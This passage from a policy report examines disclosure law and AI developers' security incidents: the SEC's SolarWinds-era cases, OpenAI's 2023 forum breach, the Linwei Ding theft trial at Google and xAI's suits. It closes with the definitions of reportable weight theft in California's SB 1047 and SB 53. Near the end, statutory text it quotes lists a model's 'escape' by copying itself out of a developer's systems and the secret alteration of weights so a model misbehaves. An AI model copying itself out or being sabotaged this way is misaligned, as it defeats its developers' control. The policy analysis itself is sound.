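No court decided whether the statement was false. The two sides told the judge in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, and on 20 November they jointly dismissed the case for good. In *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC attributed the decision to its "discretion" and added that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that the dismissal papers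 do not explain what had changed.

The SEC had more success with four technology companies that the same attackers had probably breached. Three of them learned of the intrusions in 2020 and Mimecast learned in 2021, according to the SEC announcement quoted in *Enforcement* (2024). In October 2024 all four settled charges of negligent fraud without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

| Company | What it told investors | What it left out, according to the SEC | Penalty |
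|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | Intrusions were a hypothetical risk | It had suffered two, and the attackers had copied gigabytes of data | $4 million |
| Avaya | An intruder had accessed a limited number of emails | The intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in cloud storage | $1 million |
| Check Point | Intrusions were a risk, in general terms | It knew of an actual intrusion | $995,000 |
| Mimecast | It had suffered an intrusion | What kind of code the attackers took, and how many encrypted credentials they accessed | $990,000 |

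Unlike the concealment at Yahoo and Uber, these omissions came to light because the SEC was investigating companies that the Orion attack might have affected. It could therefore compare what each company knew with what it had told investors. It could not easily do this for an intrusion at a single company that no outsider knew about.

SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented. Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure* summarises their complaint that the agency was making rules through enforcement and punishing companies for leaving out immaterial details. They have a point about Avaya and Mimecast, which had at least told investors about the intrusions. If an incomplete disclosure can draw about the same fine as no disclosure, a company has less reason to disclose voluntarily. But the kind of code that attackers took can matter a great deal.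 An AI developer that disclosed the theft of "some files" without mentioning that they were model weights would have told investors almost nothing.

### When silence is unlawful

These cases might suggest that American law punishes deception of investigators or investors, but not silence. The SEC's cases mostly fit this pattern. It penalized Yahoo, Unisys and Check Point for describing breaches as hypothetical when they knew one had occurred. When the SEC announced the Yahoo penalty, Steven Peikin, then its co-director of enforcement, said the agency does not "second-guess good faith exercises of judgment" about disclosure.

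But a listed company can hardly stay silent, because it has to discuss its main risks in its annual report. Once it knows of a serious intrusion, describing hacking only as something that might happen becomes misleading. The SEC's 8-K rule now also requires it to report material incidents. Yahoo and Unisys also broke the rules by lacking proper procedures for getting news of breaches from the security team to the people who wrote the filings, a violation that involved no deception.

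Uber also broke the law by staying silent. The hackers had taken driver's licence numbers, so state notification laws required Uber to tell the drivers, whether or not it lied to anyone.

It is less clear whether silence can be criminal obstruction. Sullivan argued that withholding information is a crime only for someone with a legal duty to disclose it. Judge Orrick disagreed, noting that Congress had included withholding in its definition of "corruptly" without mentioning any duty. The Ninth Circuit left the question open because everyone agreed that Uber had a duty to tell the FTC, and the judges were sure that the jury must have found that Sullivan caused Uber to break it. An executive with no personal duty to report can therefore be guilty of obstruction for making the company withhold information it must disclose to an investigator.

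Suppose an intruder copies a privately owned developer's model weights but takes no personal data, and no agency is investigating the company. A security chief who tells nobody outside the company would probably commit neither of Sullivan's crimes, because obstruction requires a pending proceeding and misprision requires an active step to hide the felony. If the security chief instead paid the intruder to sign a false statement that no files had been taken, misprision would become a real possibility, because the hacking statute covers theft of any kind of information. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the security chief knew the theft was a felony, which would be harder if the chief, unlike Sullivan, had never been a prosecutor.

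The developer would face more risk if it then raised money, since securities fraud law also applies to private share sales. It could also violate SB 53, which bans certain false statements by frontier developers. But in each case it would first have to say something misleading. When weights are stolen, the law therefore mostly punishes deception rather than silence, which leaves a private developer considerable room to keep quiet.

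### Whether personal liability discourages honest records

Many security officers disliked these cases. Prentice wrote for Reuters that the SolarWinds suit "rattled the cybersecurity community", and *The Sun Sets on the SolarWinds Lawsuit by the SEC* (Sivesind, 2025) described "a wave of relief" when it ended. Security officers mainly worry that staff will write fewer frank internal records if those records can be used against whoever wrote them.

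They have some reason to worry. The log in which Uber's staff compared the breach with Sullivan's testimony became important evidence at the trial. The SEC's complaint against SolarWinds drew on internal messages and presentations in which employees, including Brown, criticised the company's security. A cautious officer might discuss weaknesses by phone, or write about them only to lawyers, hoping to keep the discussion privileged. Engineers would then find it harder to learn what needed fixing, and after a breach outsiders would have fewer documents to compare with the company's public claims.

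Defenders of the prosecution can answer that Sullivan's offence lay in the inaccurate non-disclosure agreement and statements to the FTC, not in the candour of the log, which was largely accurate. Judge Orrick said that anyone who thought the case was about "judgment calls" did not understand what had happened. Good records can also protect the person who keeps them. Sullivan's lawyers cited the team's documentation in his defence, and an officer who had sent the same facts to the general counsel in writing would have been in a much stronger position.

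That answer is convincing for Uber, but weaker for SolarWinds. Brown's employer was the victim of an attack by a foreign state, and finding and describing weaknesses is a large part of a security chief's job. If every such description could later help to prove fraud, security chiefs would have good reason to fear writing things down. Still, the SEC relied on the contradiction between the internal criticism and the statement on SolarWinds' website, and the company could have corrected that statement.

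Nobody seems to have measured whether security staff put less in writing because of these cases. Companies can also protect themselves by promising less in public. An AI developer that replaced a specific description of its controls with a general assurance that it takes security seriously would be harder to sue, and a later break-in would be less likely to prove the assurance false.

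## The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details of how the company designed its AI. OpenAI told its employees and its board that spring, but not the public, the FBI or any other law enforcement agency. It probably broke no law by not disclosing the breach. The public learned of it about fifteen months after employees did, when The New York Times published the story on 4 July 2024.

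### What outsiders know about the break-in

The Times article, which the Honolulu Star-Advertiser also ran as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), relies on two anonymous sources who knew about the incident. They said the hacker took the details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not get into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told employees about the intrusion at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023.

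Other accounts from that week, such as Reuters' *NYT* (2024), repeat the newspaper's reporting, so they are not independent evidence. But OpenAI has confirmed the outline. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that a spokesperson said the company had "identified and fixed the underlying issue" and had told its board and employees about this in 2023.

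These accounts leave out how the hacker got in, how long the access lasted and how OpenAI noticed. The intrusion happened early in the year and the staff meeting took place in April, so OpenAI took at most about four months to detect it, but it could have taken only a day.

The most reassuring detail, that the hacker never reached the models, comes from the two anonymous people, who may have been repeating what executives said at the meeting. The claim is quite likely true, because a developer can guard its weights much more tightly than a forum its researchers use every day, but only OpenAI has the logs that would prove it.

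Design details are also less useful to most thieves than the weights, because a thief with only the design still has to gather data and pay for training. But the details could be very useful to a rival that already has the data and chips, because they might reveal which of OpenAI's expensive experiments had worked.

### The reasons for keeping quiet

The two people also told the Times that the executives decided not to disclose the intrusion publicly because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They said the executives also saw no threat to national security, because the executives knew of no link to a foreign state and believed the hacker was a private individual.

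The first reason is consistent with breach notification laws, which protect people's data and not a company's research. It explains why OpenAI did not have to write to its customers, but not why the company could not have announced the break-in anyway, at least once it had fixed the flaw.

The second reason is weaker, because a private individual can sell stolen designs to a government or post them online, so the danger doesn't depend only on who took them. OpenAI may have had good evidence about the hacker's identity, but it has not published any. If the company had told the FBI about the intrusion, the bureau might have been able to check OpenAI's conclusion against what it knew from other cases.

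The executives could have made a better argument, that the technology was not yet very dangerous. Daniela Amodei, the president of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, told the Times in June 2024 that the theft of her company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. If that was true of a leading model in 2024, it was presumably also true of design notes from early 2023. The argument would be much harder to make about the models of late 2026.

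### The disclosure rules in April 2023

None of the main American or European rules clearly required OpenAI to report the intrusion.

| Rule | Why it did not clearly apply |
|---|---|
| State breach notification laws | The hacker reportedly took technical discussions, not personal data. |
| GDPR | It covers personal data more broadly, but it generally does not reach an American employer's handling of messages from staff in the United States. |
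| SEC rule on material cyber incidents | The SEC had not yet adopted it, and OpenAI was not a listed company. |
| CIRCIA | Congress had passed the law, but the duty to report had to wait for a final rule. |
| The federal crime of misprision | OpenAI is only known to have stayed silent, which is not enough. |

If an employee had posted somebody's social security number in the forum and the hacker had copied it, state laws would have required OpenAI to notify that person. Outsiders cannot rule this out, but there is no sign that it happened.

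OpenAI also behaved very differently from Uber. Its executives told the whole staff about the breach, and nobody has reported that they paid the hacker or misled an investigator.

The law changed little during those fifteen months. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights, but not to report break-ins. In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies wrote in an open letter that the companies had "only weak obligations" to share information about risks and protective measures with governments, and none to share it with civil society. SB 53 would probably not have covered the intrusion either, because the hacker reportedly took no weights.

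The letter, reproduced in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (Saunders, 2024), also helps to explain how a secret that the whole staff knew could last so long. The signatories said that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking out, and that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity. An OpenAI employee who told a newspaper about the intrusion would therefore have taken a considerable risk, and could not easily have claimed to be exposing a crime, since the company's silence was probably legal.

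### What OpenAI said about its security

OpenAI made several public statements about security in the months around the staff meeting. On 11 April 2023 it announced a bug bounty programme and wrote that "transparency and collaboration are crucial" to dealing with security flaws (OpenAI, 2023). Employees heard about the intrusion the same month.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, went into more detail in his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), which OpenAI's website dates 22 June 2023. Its cybersecurity section does not mention the intrusion, but it contains several claims that can be compared with it.

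Altman wrote that OpenAI did not distribute the weights of its most powerful models to anyone except its partner Microsoft. The intrusion, as reported, is consistent with this. It would be evidence that the weights were safe only if the hacker had tried to reach them and failed, and there is no public information about whether that happened.

Altman also wrote that OpenAI had built controls "to prevent and monitor for model and data exfiltration". The hacker did take data, so prevention failed at least once. The monitoring may have worked, if that was how the company found out. His claim that OpenAI maintained "strict internal security controls" is so general that almost no intrusion could disprove it.

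Altman's claim that OpenAI aimed to make its security programme "as transparent as possible" is the hardest to reconcile with the company's silence about the intrusion. His example was an online portal where customers and others could review the company's controls and audit reports. They could have read about the controls there without learning that a hacker had recently got past some of them. The silence does not make Altman's statement false, because he was describing an aim, but a senator who read the testimony would have formed too favourable a picture.

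Saunders, a former OpenAI engineer, gave the same subcommittee stronger evidence about the weights in September 2024. Saunders testified that for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let Saunders or hundreds of other engineers bypass the access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4. This testimony is hard to reconcile with Altman's account of controls against insiders, but it is one person's recollection, and Saunders did not say when the periods were. If one of them included early 2023, an intruder who took over the right engineer's account might have been able to reach much more than the forum.

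### Aschenbrenner's memo and dismissal

Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. In June 2024, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that in 2023 he had written an internal memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. Several colleagues and managers read it, and most said it was helpful. A few weeks later, what he called a major security incident prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members.

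Aschenbrenner said the board then pressed OpenAI's leaders about security, and that the leaders were very unhappy with him. The human resources department gave him an official warning for sharing the memo with the board. He said someone in the department told him it was racist to worry about spying by the Chinese Communist Party. He conceded that he had probably not been very diplomatic.

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking* that the company had also fired a colleague of his, and that it was unclear what the two had leaked. Aschenbrenner said the supposed leak was a document about future safety and security measures that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, after removing a sensitive detail. When he asked what was confidential in it, OpenAI pointed to a line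 about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028. He also said the company told him it would only have warned him for sharing the document if it had not already warned him over the memo.

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later, its spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, told the Times that the company appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". His account and OpenAI's may conflict less than they seem to, since OpenAI could have had no objection to the concerns themselves but held it against him that he bypassed his managers and went to the board. Even so, an employee who heard his story might have hesitated to take a security problem to the directors.

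### Whether there was a second incident

The Times treated the incident Aschenbrenner described in his interview as the forum breach, but the dates are hard to reconcile. Bourgeois told the newspaper that OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told the board about it before Aschenbrenner joined the company. Aschenbrenner said the incident occurred a few weeks after he wrote his memo, when he already worked there. He was an early member of the superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023, three months after the staff meeting about the forum breach.

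One of them may have misremembered the dates. Aschenbrenner may have meant that he first heard about the forum breach a few weeks after writing the memo. Or there may have been two incidents, in which case OpenAI has apparently never publicly described the second. According to a footnote in the interview transcript, an item previously linked there was not the incident he meant, but this does not establish which explanation is correct.

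A second break-in would make OpenAI's record of disclosure look considerably worse, but the evidence for one is too thin to count it. A dated report to almost any authority would probably have settled whether there were one or two. Without such a report, outsiders have to infer the number from a podcast and a spokesperson's reply.

### Fifteen months of silence and what followed

From April 2023 to July 2024, OpenAI's public record showed no sign of this intrusion, even though its whole workforce knew that someone had broken in. The lack of news was therefore very weak evidence about the company's security. Other developers may have had similar intrusions that stayed secret. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer whom Jackson quotes, predicted that this one was likely to be one of many.

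OpenAI's silence is much weaker evidence about how well it protected its models. A company with excellent security could also have its staff forum breached and not announce it. The episode also doesn't show that OpenAI hid the breach because it was serious, since executives might equally have kept quiet because they thought it was minor.

The story came out because two anonymous sources and Aschenbrenner were willing to talk. Aschenbrenner had alluded to an incident on the podcast a month earlier. He told Patel that OpenAI had offered him equity worth close to a million dollars, but that he had refused to sign the non-disclosure agreement that came with it. A former employee who needed the money might have signed and said nothing.

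On 22 July 2024 five members of the U.S. Senate (2024) cited the Times report in a letter to Altman. They asked how OpenAI would prevent the theft of its models, research and intellectual property, and whether employees had raised concerns about its cybersecurity. They did not ask what the hacker had taken, how the hacker had got in or when OpenAI had noticed, so the company could have answered every question without revealing anything more about the intrusion. According to NDTV, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that the company was dedicated to "rigorous safety protocols" and that employees had ways to raise concerns.

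No more details of the forum breach seem to have become public since July 2024. That October, OpenAI announced a different attack. A suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed OpenAI staff attachments containing malware that could have taken screenshots and copied data. According to Fortune (2024), the company said its security controls had stopped the emails before they reached employees' corporate accounts.

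OpenAI volunteered news of a failed attack after keeping quiet about an earlier one that had succeeded. This fits the pattern Amir, Levi and Livne inferred from share prices, that companies disclose milder attacks and withhold worse ones. Two attacks are far too few to establish a habit, and OpenAI may have become more open after the criticism that summer. But someone who knew only about the attacks OpenAI had announced would have heard only about the controls that worked.

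## Insider theft cases and what court files reveal about AI company security

In January 2026, members of Google's security team explained in court how an engineer had copied confidential files for almost a year without them noticing. The engineer, Linwei Ding, was on trial in San Francisco for stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors and defence lawyers argued about Google's controls in public, so outsiders know much more about how Ding got past them than about the 2023 hack of OpenAI's staff forum, where they still know very little about how the hacker got in.

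Ding did not take model weights, so his case is only indirect evidence about how well Google protects them. But it shows in unusual detail how an insider theft at a leading AI developer went unnoticed.

### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centres where it trains and runs AI models such as Gemini, and gave him access to the confidential documents he needed for this work. According to the Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded confidential material to a personal account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023.

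The known size of the theft grew as the case went on. In the Department of Justice's original *Indictment* (2024), prosecutors counted more than 500 files. A year later they counted more than 1,000. Their final figure was 1,255 documents totaling about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. They argued that 105 of these documents contained trade secrets.

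The trade secrets fell into seven categories. Three covered Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the AI chips it designs, and the machines and software built around them. Two covered its systems of graphics processing units (GPUs), which it buys from another company. The other two covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines. Together the documents described how Google makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They might have helped a rival build a better computer for training models, but they did not include a model.

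Prosecutors and the defence disagreed about how useful the documents would be. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding could use them to "skip huge parts of the design process", which had taken Google more than ten years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). *Google's Allegedly Stolen AI Secrets Not Valuable, Jury Told* (Eslinger, 2026) reported a defence expert's testimony that nobody could replicate Google's technology from the documents and that they had minimal value to competitors. Both sides may be partly right, because the documents could have saved a large chip company a lot of time and still been of little use to Ding's own startup, which had hired two full-time employees and one part-timer.

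### How Google found out

Ding started talking to a recruiter in China in 2020. In June 2022, less than a month after his first uploads, a Beijing company called Rongshu offered him a job as chief technology officer. He spent the following winter in China and helped Rongshu look for investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned to build a computing platform for training large models. He did not tell Google about either company.

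On 24 November 2023, Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors at a conference in Beijing. In one of his slides, he proposed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform and adapt it to Chinese conditions, according to The Wire China's account of the trial.

Google first noticed a problem about a week later, when Ding uploaded 66 files from China to a second personal account. Some of them contained information about Google employees, so the security team suspected he was about to leave and recruit his colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned him by video. Ding said he had no other job, wasn't looking for one, and had wanted the files as evidence of his work. He then signed a statement that he had deleted all of Google's confidential information, and Fuller closed the case.

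It was one in the morning where Ding was. Fuller testified that the room was very dark and that he had the impression Ding was not in the office. That week, Ding's intern had been using Ding's badge, at his request, to open doors at Google's offices in California.

The closed inquiry had consequences, because Ding downloaded the trade secrets to his own computer after signing the statement. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* dates the download to less than two weeks before he resigned, and he resigned on 26 December.

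Around 29 December somebody outside Google told the company about the Beijing presentation. The security team cut off Ding's access, searched his network activity logs and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Google went to the FBI on 5 January 2024. Agents searched Ding's home the next morning, one day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

The detection lag was about 587 days, nearly five times the median that Mandiant found for espionage cases in 2025. Without the tip, Google might not have discovered the uploads even then.

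Google still had records of uploads from 19 months earlier, which many companies would have deleted by then, so poor record-keeping was not the problem. If Fuller had searched Ding's history on 8 December, he would probably have found the uploads three weeks sooner, before the download.

### Google's controls on paper and in practice

Information counts as a trade secret under American law only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Prosecutors therefore had to show that Google's security was reasonable, and Ding's lawyers had a strong reason to show that it wasn't. Few other proceedings give a company's opponents such a good reason to examine its security.

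Prosecutors listed Google's controls in the 2025 indictment. The table compares four of them with evidence about how they worked. Most of the evidence comes from The Wire China, and the defence's figure of 160,000 people comes from Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

| Control, as prosecutors described it | How it worked in Ding's case |
|---|---|
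| Software monitored and logged certain transfers out of Google's network | It logged Ding's uploads for almost a year, but nobody acted on them |
| An alert went to the security team if an employee's badge and login were in different places | Google did not flag the mismatch in December 2023, when Ding's laptop was in China and his badge was in California |
| Google automatically limited the network access of employees travelling to China | Ding uploaded files from the network while he was in China |
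| Only employees whose jobs related to the subject could open the trade secrets | Defence lawyers said that over 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents |

Matt Linton, a member of the team that investigated Ding, explained the first failure. Google's monitoring software relied partly on information about a document's origin and author, and Ding had copied the contents without this information. The software also had to track about six million uploads and downloads a day. At that rate, it would have recorded some two billion while Ding was taking his 1,255 documents.

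These numbers make the first failure easier to understand, but they are no excuse for the second. The location alert was supposed to catch exactly this mismatch between a badge in California and a laptop in China, which involved no clever copying. The intern testified that employees often swiped badges for one another after Google began requiring them to come to the office. If so, the badge records were unreliable well before Ding took advantage of them.

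Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's handling of the insider threat "horrific". That judgement is harsh and made with hindsight, but it seems fair for Google's conduct in December 2023. By then Google had caught an employee moving confidential files to a personal account, and it took his word that he had deleted them.

The access figure is more doubtful because it comes from the defence. Ding's lawyers also said that some documents had no confidentiality notice, that Google's labelling system made no sense, and that some of the information had already appeared in patents. The jury still convicted Ding of theft in all seven categories, so it must have found that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect at least one trade secret in each.

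But "reasonable" is a low standard compared with the claims AI developers make about protecting their weights. A company can meet it with passwords, guards, training and confidentiality agreements, and still have one employee steal 14,000 pages. The verdict therefore doesn't show that Google's security was good, and winning a similar case over stolen weights wouldn't show that a developer had kept them "highly protected".

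### The convictions and the partial acquittal

Prosecutors charged Ding twice for each category of documents, once with theft of trade secrets and once with economic espionage. For theft, they had to prove that he took the secrets for the economic benefit of someone other than Google, knowing or intending that this would harm Google. For economic espionage, they had to prove that he knew or intended that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body or agent acting for one.

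Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were personal notes to help him remember his work. They pointed out that he had copied them but never used, sold or shared them. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had sent the documents to anyone or opened them after the uploads. They relied on the timing, telling the jury that he uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail.

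On 29 January 2026 the jury took about three hours to convict him on all 14 counts. An FBI official called it the first conviction for economic espionage related to AI.

The seven espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. Judge Vince Chhabria had doubts about the dates, because Ding finished the uploads in spring 2023 but the evidence that he wanted to work with the Chinese state came from that autumn, when he sought state-linked customers and applied to a government talent programme. Prosecutors tried to address this by citing the December 2023 download. The judge replied that he did not see how "moving the stuff he already stole to a different medium" could be theft, and said that prosecutors had not presented the download to the jury as one, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

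In June the judge refused to overturn the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026)). On 20 August he acquitted Ding of espionage, writing that the evidence merely suggested Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023 (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

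On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to a year in prison, less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. He must also cover Google's losses of nearly $190,000 and pay a fine. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), and $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). By October he was appealing against his conviction (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

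Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the United States also sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding that month. The government could impose these sanctions without proving in court that Ding had worked for China.

The acquittal shows how hard it can be to say whom a thief was working for, which matters for a security claim like ASL-3 that excludes some state attackers. The FBI had Ding's messages, accounts and business plans, and a jury agreed with prosecutors that he intended to benefit the Chinese government. The judge still found the evidence insufficient to prove that intention beyond reasonable doubt, though he may have had it. A company deciding whom to blame a few days after a theft would usually have much less evidence.

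### How far the case bears on weights

Google DeepMind published its first safety framework in May 2024, a year after Ding's main uploads ended, so his theft cannot be evidence that Google broke a promise in it.

The case also doesn't show that he could have taken Gemini's weights in the same way. Thousands of engineers may need to read about a company's chips, but far fewer need direct access to the files that contain its best model. Those files are also much larger than notes and screenshots, so a limit on outgoing traffic might block them while letting 14,000 pages through.

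Other controls protect both documents and weights. An employee who secretly runs a company in China is a risk to both, and so is an investigator who closes a case without checking the employee's earlier activity. If Google had claimed in 2023 that it would quickly notice an insider working for a rival, Ding's case would have been strong evidence against that claim.

The case also raises a difficulty for developers that exclude "sophisticated insiders" from their security claims, as Anthropic does, because people could reasonably disagree about whether a theft counted against the claim, even with a full trial record. If an employee like Ding copied the weights of a model under ASL-3, the company could call him sophisticated because he had evaded its monitoring for 19 months. A critic could respond by citing the judge's description of Ding's theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", quoted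 in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

### xAI's suits against a former engineer and OpenAI

Companies can also sue over a suspected theft. On 28 August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had resigned to take a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had copied confidential files from a company laptop on 25 July, that it had discovered the copying on 11 August while reviewing its security logs, and that Li had admitted it at a meeting a few days later.

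According to xAI, detection took 17 days and did not depend on a tip. That would be far better than Google did with Ding, but xAI wrote this account for its own lawsuit. In early September, Judge Rita Lin temporarily restricted Li's work on generative AI. Judges issue such orders to prevent harm during a case, so this one was not a finding that Li had stolen anything.

Later that month xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired Li and other xAI employees to obtain xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this and called the suit part of a harassment campaign by Musk. In February 2026 Lin dismissed the complaint but allowed xAI to file a new one. She found that xAI had made allegations about its former employees but had not adequately alleged misconduct by OpenAI itself. She did not decide whether the employees had taken anything.

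xAI's main allegations concerned source code and other confidential information, not the theft of weights. They still bear on one of its own security claims. In August 2025, the month it sued Li, xAI published a safety framework stating that its security was sufficient to prevent a motivated non-state actor from stealing critical model information. If Li took such information, xAI's complaint is evidence against its framework. The company could reply that it had meant to cover outside attackers, or that the files were not critical. Since a court deciding whether Li or OpenAI broke the law would not need to settle either point, the framework could escape examination even if the suit went to trial.

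### Which thefts reach court

The thefts that reach court are not a representative sample, because a company must first notice the theft. Ding made this unusually easy by publicly advertising his Google experience under his own name. Without the tip, he would have been on a plane nine days later. A more discreet thief might have left with the same documents and never been charged.

Court files therefore probably overrepresent careless thieves. This makes Ding's 587 days more worrying, because someone who tried harder to stay hidden could presumably have gone undetected for longer. It also means nobody can use the number of prosecutions to estimate how common insider theft is.

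The company must then decide to involve the authorities. Google did so within about a week of learning about the earlier uploads. But it had dealt with the 66 files privately, with an interview and a signed statement. Without the tip, the public would probably not have heard about those files either.

Companies also have their own reasons for suing. xAI competes with OpenAI for staff and customers, and its owner was already in a legal fight with OpenAI. Suing a departing engineer can deter other employees from theft, and can slow down a rival even if the suit fails. A company has much less reason to sue when the thief is unknown or when the case would mainly reveal its own poor security.

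Prosecutors also choose which cases to bring. In 2022, the Biden administration ended the China Initiative, a programme against Chinese economic espionage, after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics. The Wire China describes Ding's case, a brazen theft of critical technology from a major American company, as the kind of case the Justice Department then wanted to focus on. Prosecutors might have been less interested in an engineer who took the same documents to a competitor in California.

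Even when a case is filed, the public may learn little about the company's security. Judges can seal technical evidence to protect the trade secret at issue. Civil cases often settle, and most criminal defendants plead guilty. In June 2026, an Israeli citizen working in Arizona was sentenced to time served after admitting a conspiracy to steal semiconductor design data, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case*. The designs may have had nothing to do with AI, but the case shows that a prosecution can end without defence lawyers questioning the victim's security staff at trial.

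### Testimony compared with a company's own report

If Google had written an incident report on 8 December 2023, when Fuller closed his inquiry, it could have misstated the theft in good faith. Google might have reported that an employee had moved 66 files to a personal account to keep a record of his work, had since deleted them and had no plans to leave. In fact, Ding had taken about 19 times as many documents over the previous year and a half, was running a company in China and was about to resign.

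The trial produced a much better account, partly because the FBI obtained a warrant for Ding's personal accounts and seized his devices, which Google could not do. Prosecutors could show the jury his messages to business partners, and the intern had to explain the badge under oath. Sworn witnesses can still lie or be mistaken, but they risk prosecution for lying, and the other side can question them.

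That questioning matters because court filings can be as one-sided as a company's report. In both indictments, prosecutors described the location alert as one of Google's reasonable protections and recounted how the intern swiped Ding's badge while Ding was in China. They did not mention that Google had failed to flag the mismatch, and someone who read only the indictments could easily have missed it. Prosecutors had to convince the jury that Google's security was reasonable, so they had no reason to dwell on its failures.

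A civil complaint like xAI's deserves even more caution than an indictment, because a company can file one without a grand jury first finding probable cause. The company's lawyers must have some basis for what they write, but they choose the facts that help their client.

Trials are also slow. Google discovered the uploads in December 2023, the public learned of them in March 2024, and Google's security staff testified in January 2026. The company had two years to change its controls before they testified, so their testimony was good evidence about Google's security in 2022 and 2023 but much weaker evidence about how it protected the models it was selling during the trial.

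A mandatory report could reach an authority within weeks. A reporting rule could also cover incidents with no known culprit, which would never lead to a criminal trial, and could require every company to answer the same questions. The Ding jury only had to decide whether one man was guilty, so nobody had to establish why the location alert had failed, whether Google had since fixed it, or whether an employee with access to Gemini's weights could have copied them unnoticed.

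## How American state laws came to define a reportable weight theft, 2024 to 2026

A mandatory report can reach an authority years before a trial would, but only if the law counts the incident as reportable. California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report incidents, but all three states' laws cover a theft of model weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury". A bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 covered thefts that raised the risk of a catastrophe, and a July 2025 draft of SB 53, the state's current law, covered every theft. The condition of death or injury appeared in SB 53 on 5 September 2025, about a week before the final votes, and nobody has publicly said who asked for it.

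### SB 1047 and thefts that raise the risk of harm

State senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as passed in late August 2024, would have required developers to report an AI safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours of learning about it, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one had happened.

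The bill's list of incidents included "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of the weights. This was broad enough to cover a company publishing its weights by mistake or a model copying itself out of the company's systems. But an event on the list counted only if it "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Critical harms included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage.

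SB 1047 therefore also set a condition for reporting a theft, but a theft could meet it before anyone was hurt. The number of thefts developers would have had to report depends on how dangerous the stolen models were. Daniela Amodei's view in 2024 was that stealing a leading model would probably do society no great harm. A developer that agreed could have argued that such a theft did not demonstrably raise the risk of mass casualties.

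The bill's security requirements were also stricter than SB 53's. It would have required developers to take reasonable measures against theft, including theft by "advanced persistent threats", which are skilled and well-funded attackers such as state hacking groups. SB 53 requires the largest developers to describe their security and follow that description, but does not set a standard for it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security. He then asked a group of experts to advise on regulating frontier models, and Wiener drew on their June 2025 report for SB 53.

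### The draft of July 2025

The version of SB 53 dated 8 July 2025 had the widest definition of any of these texts. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53* (2025), critical safety incidents included any unauthorized access to, "modification of, or exfiltration of" a foundation model's weights. The definition set no further condition, so a developer would not have had to decide whether a theft was dangerous. The word "modification" also covered sabotage, such as secretly altering a model to misbehave.

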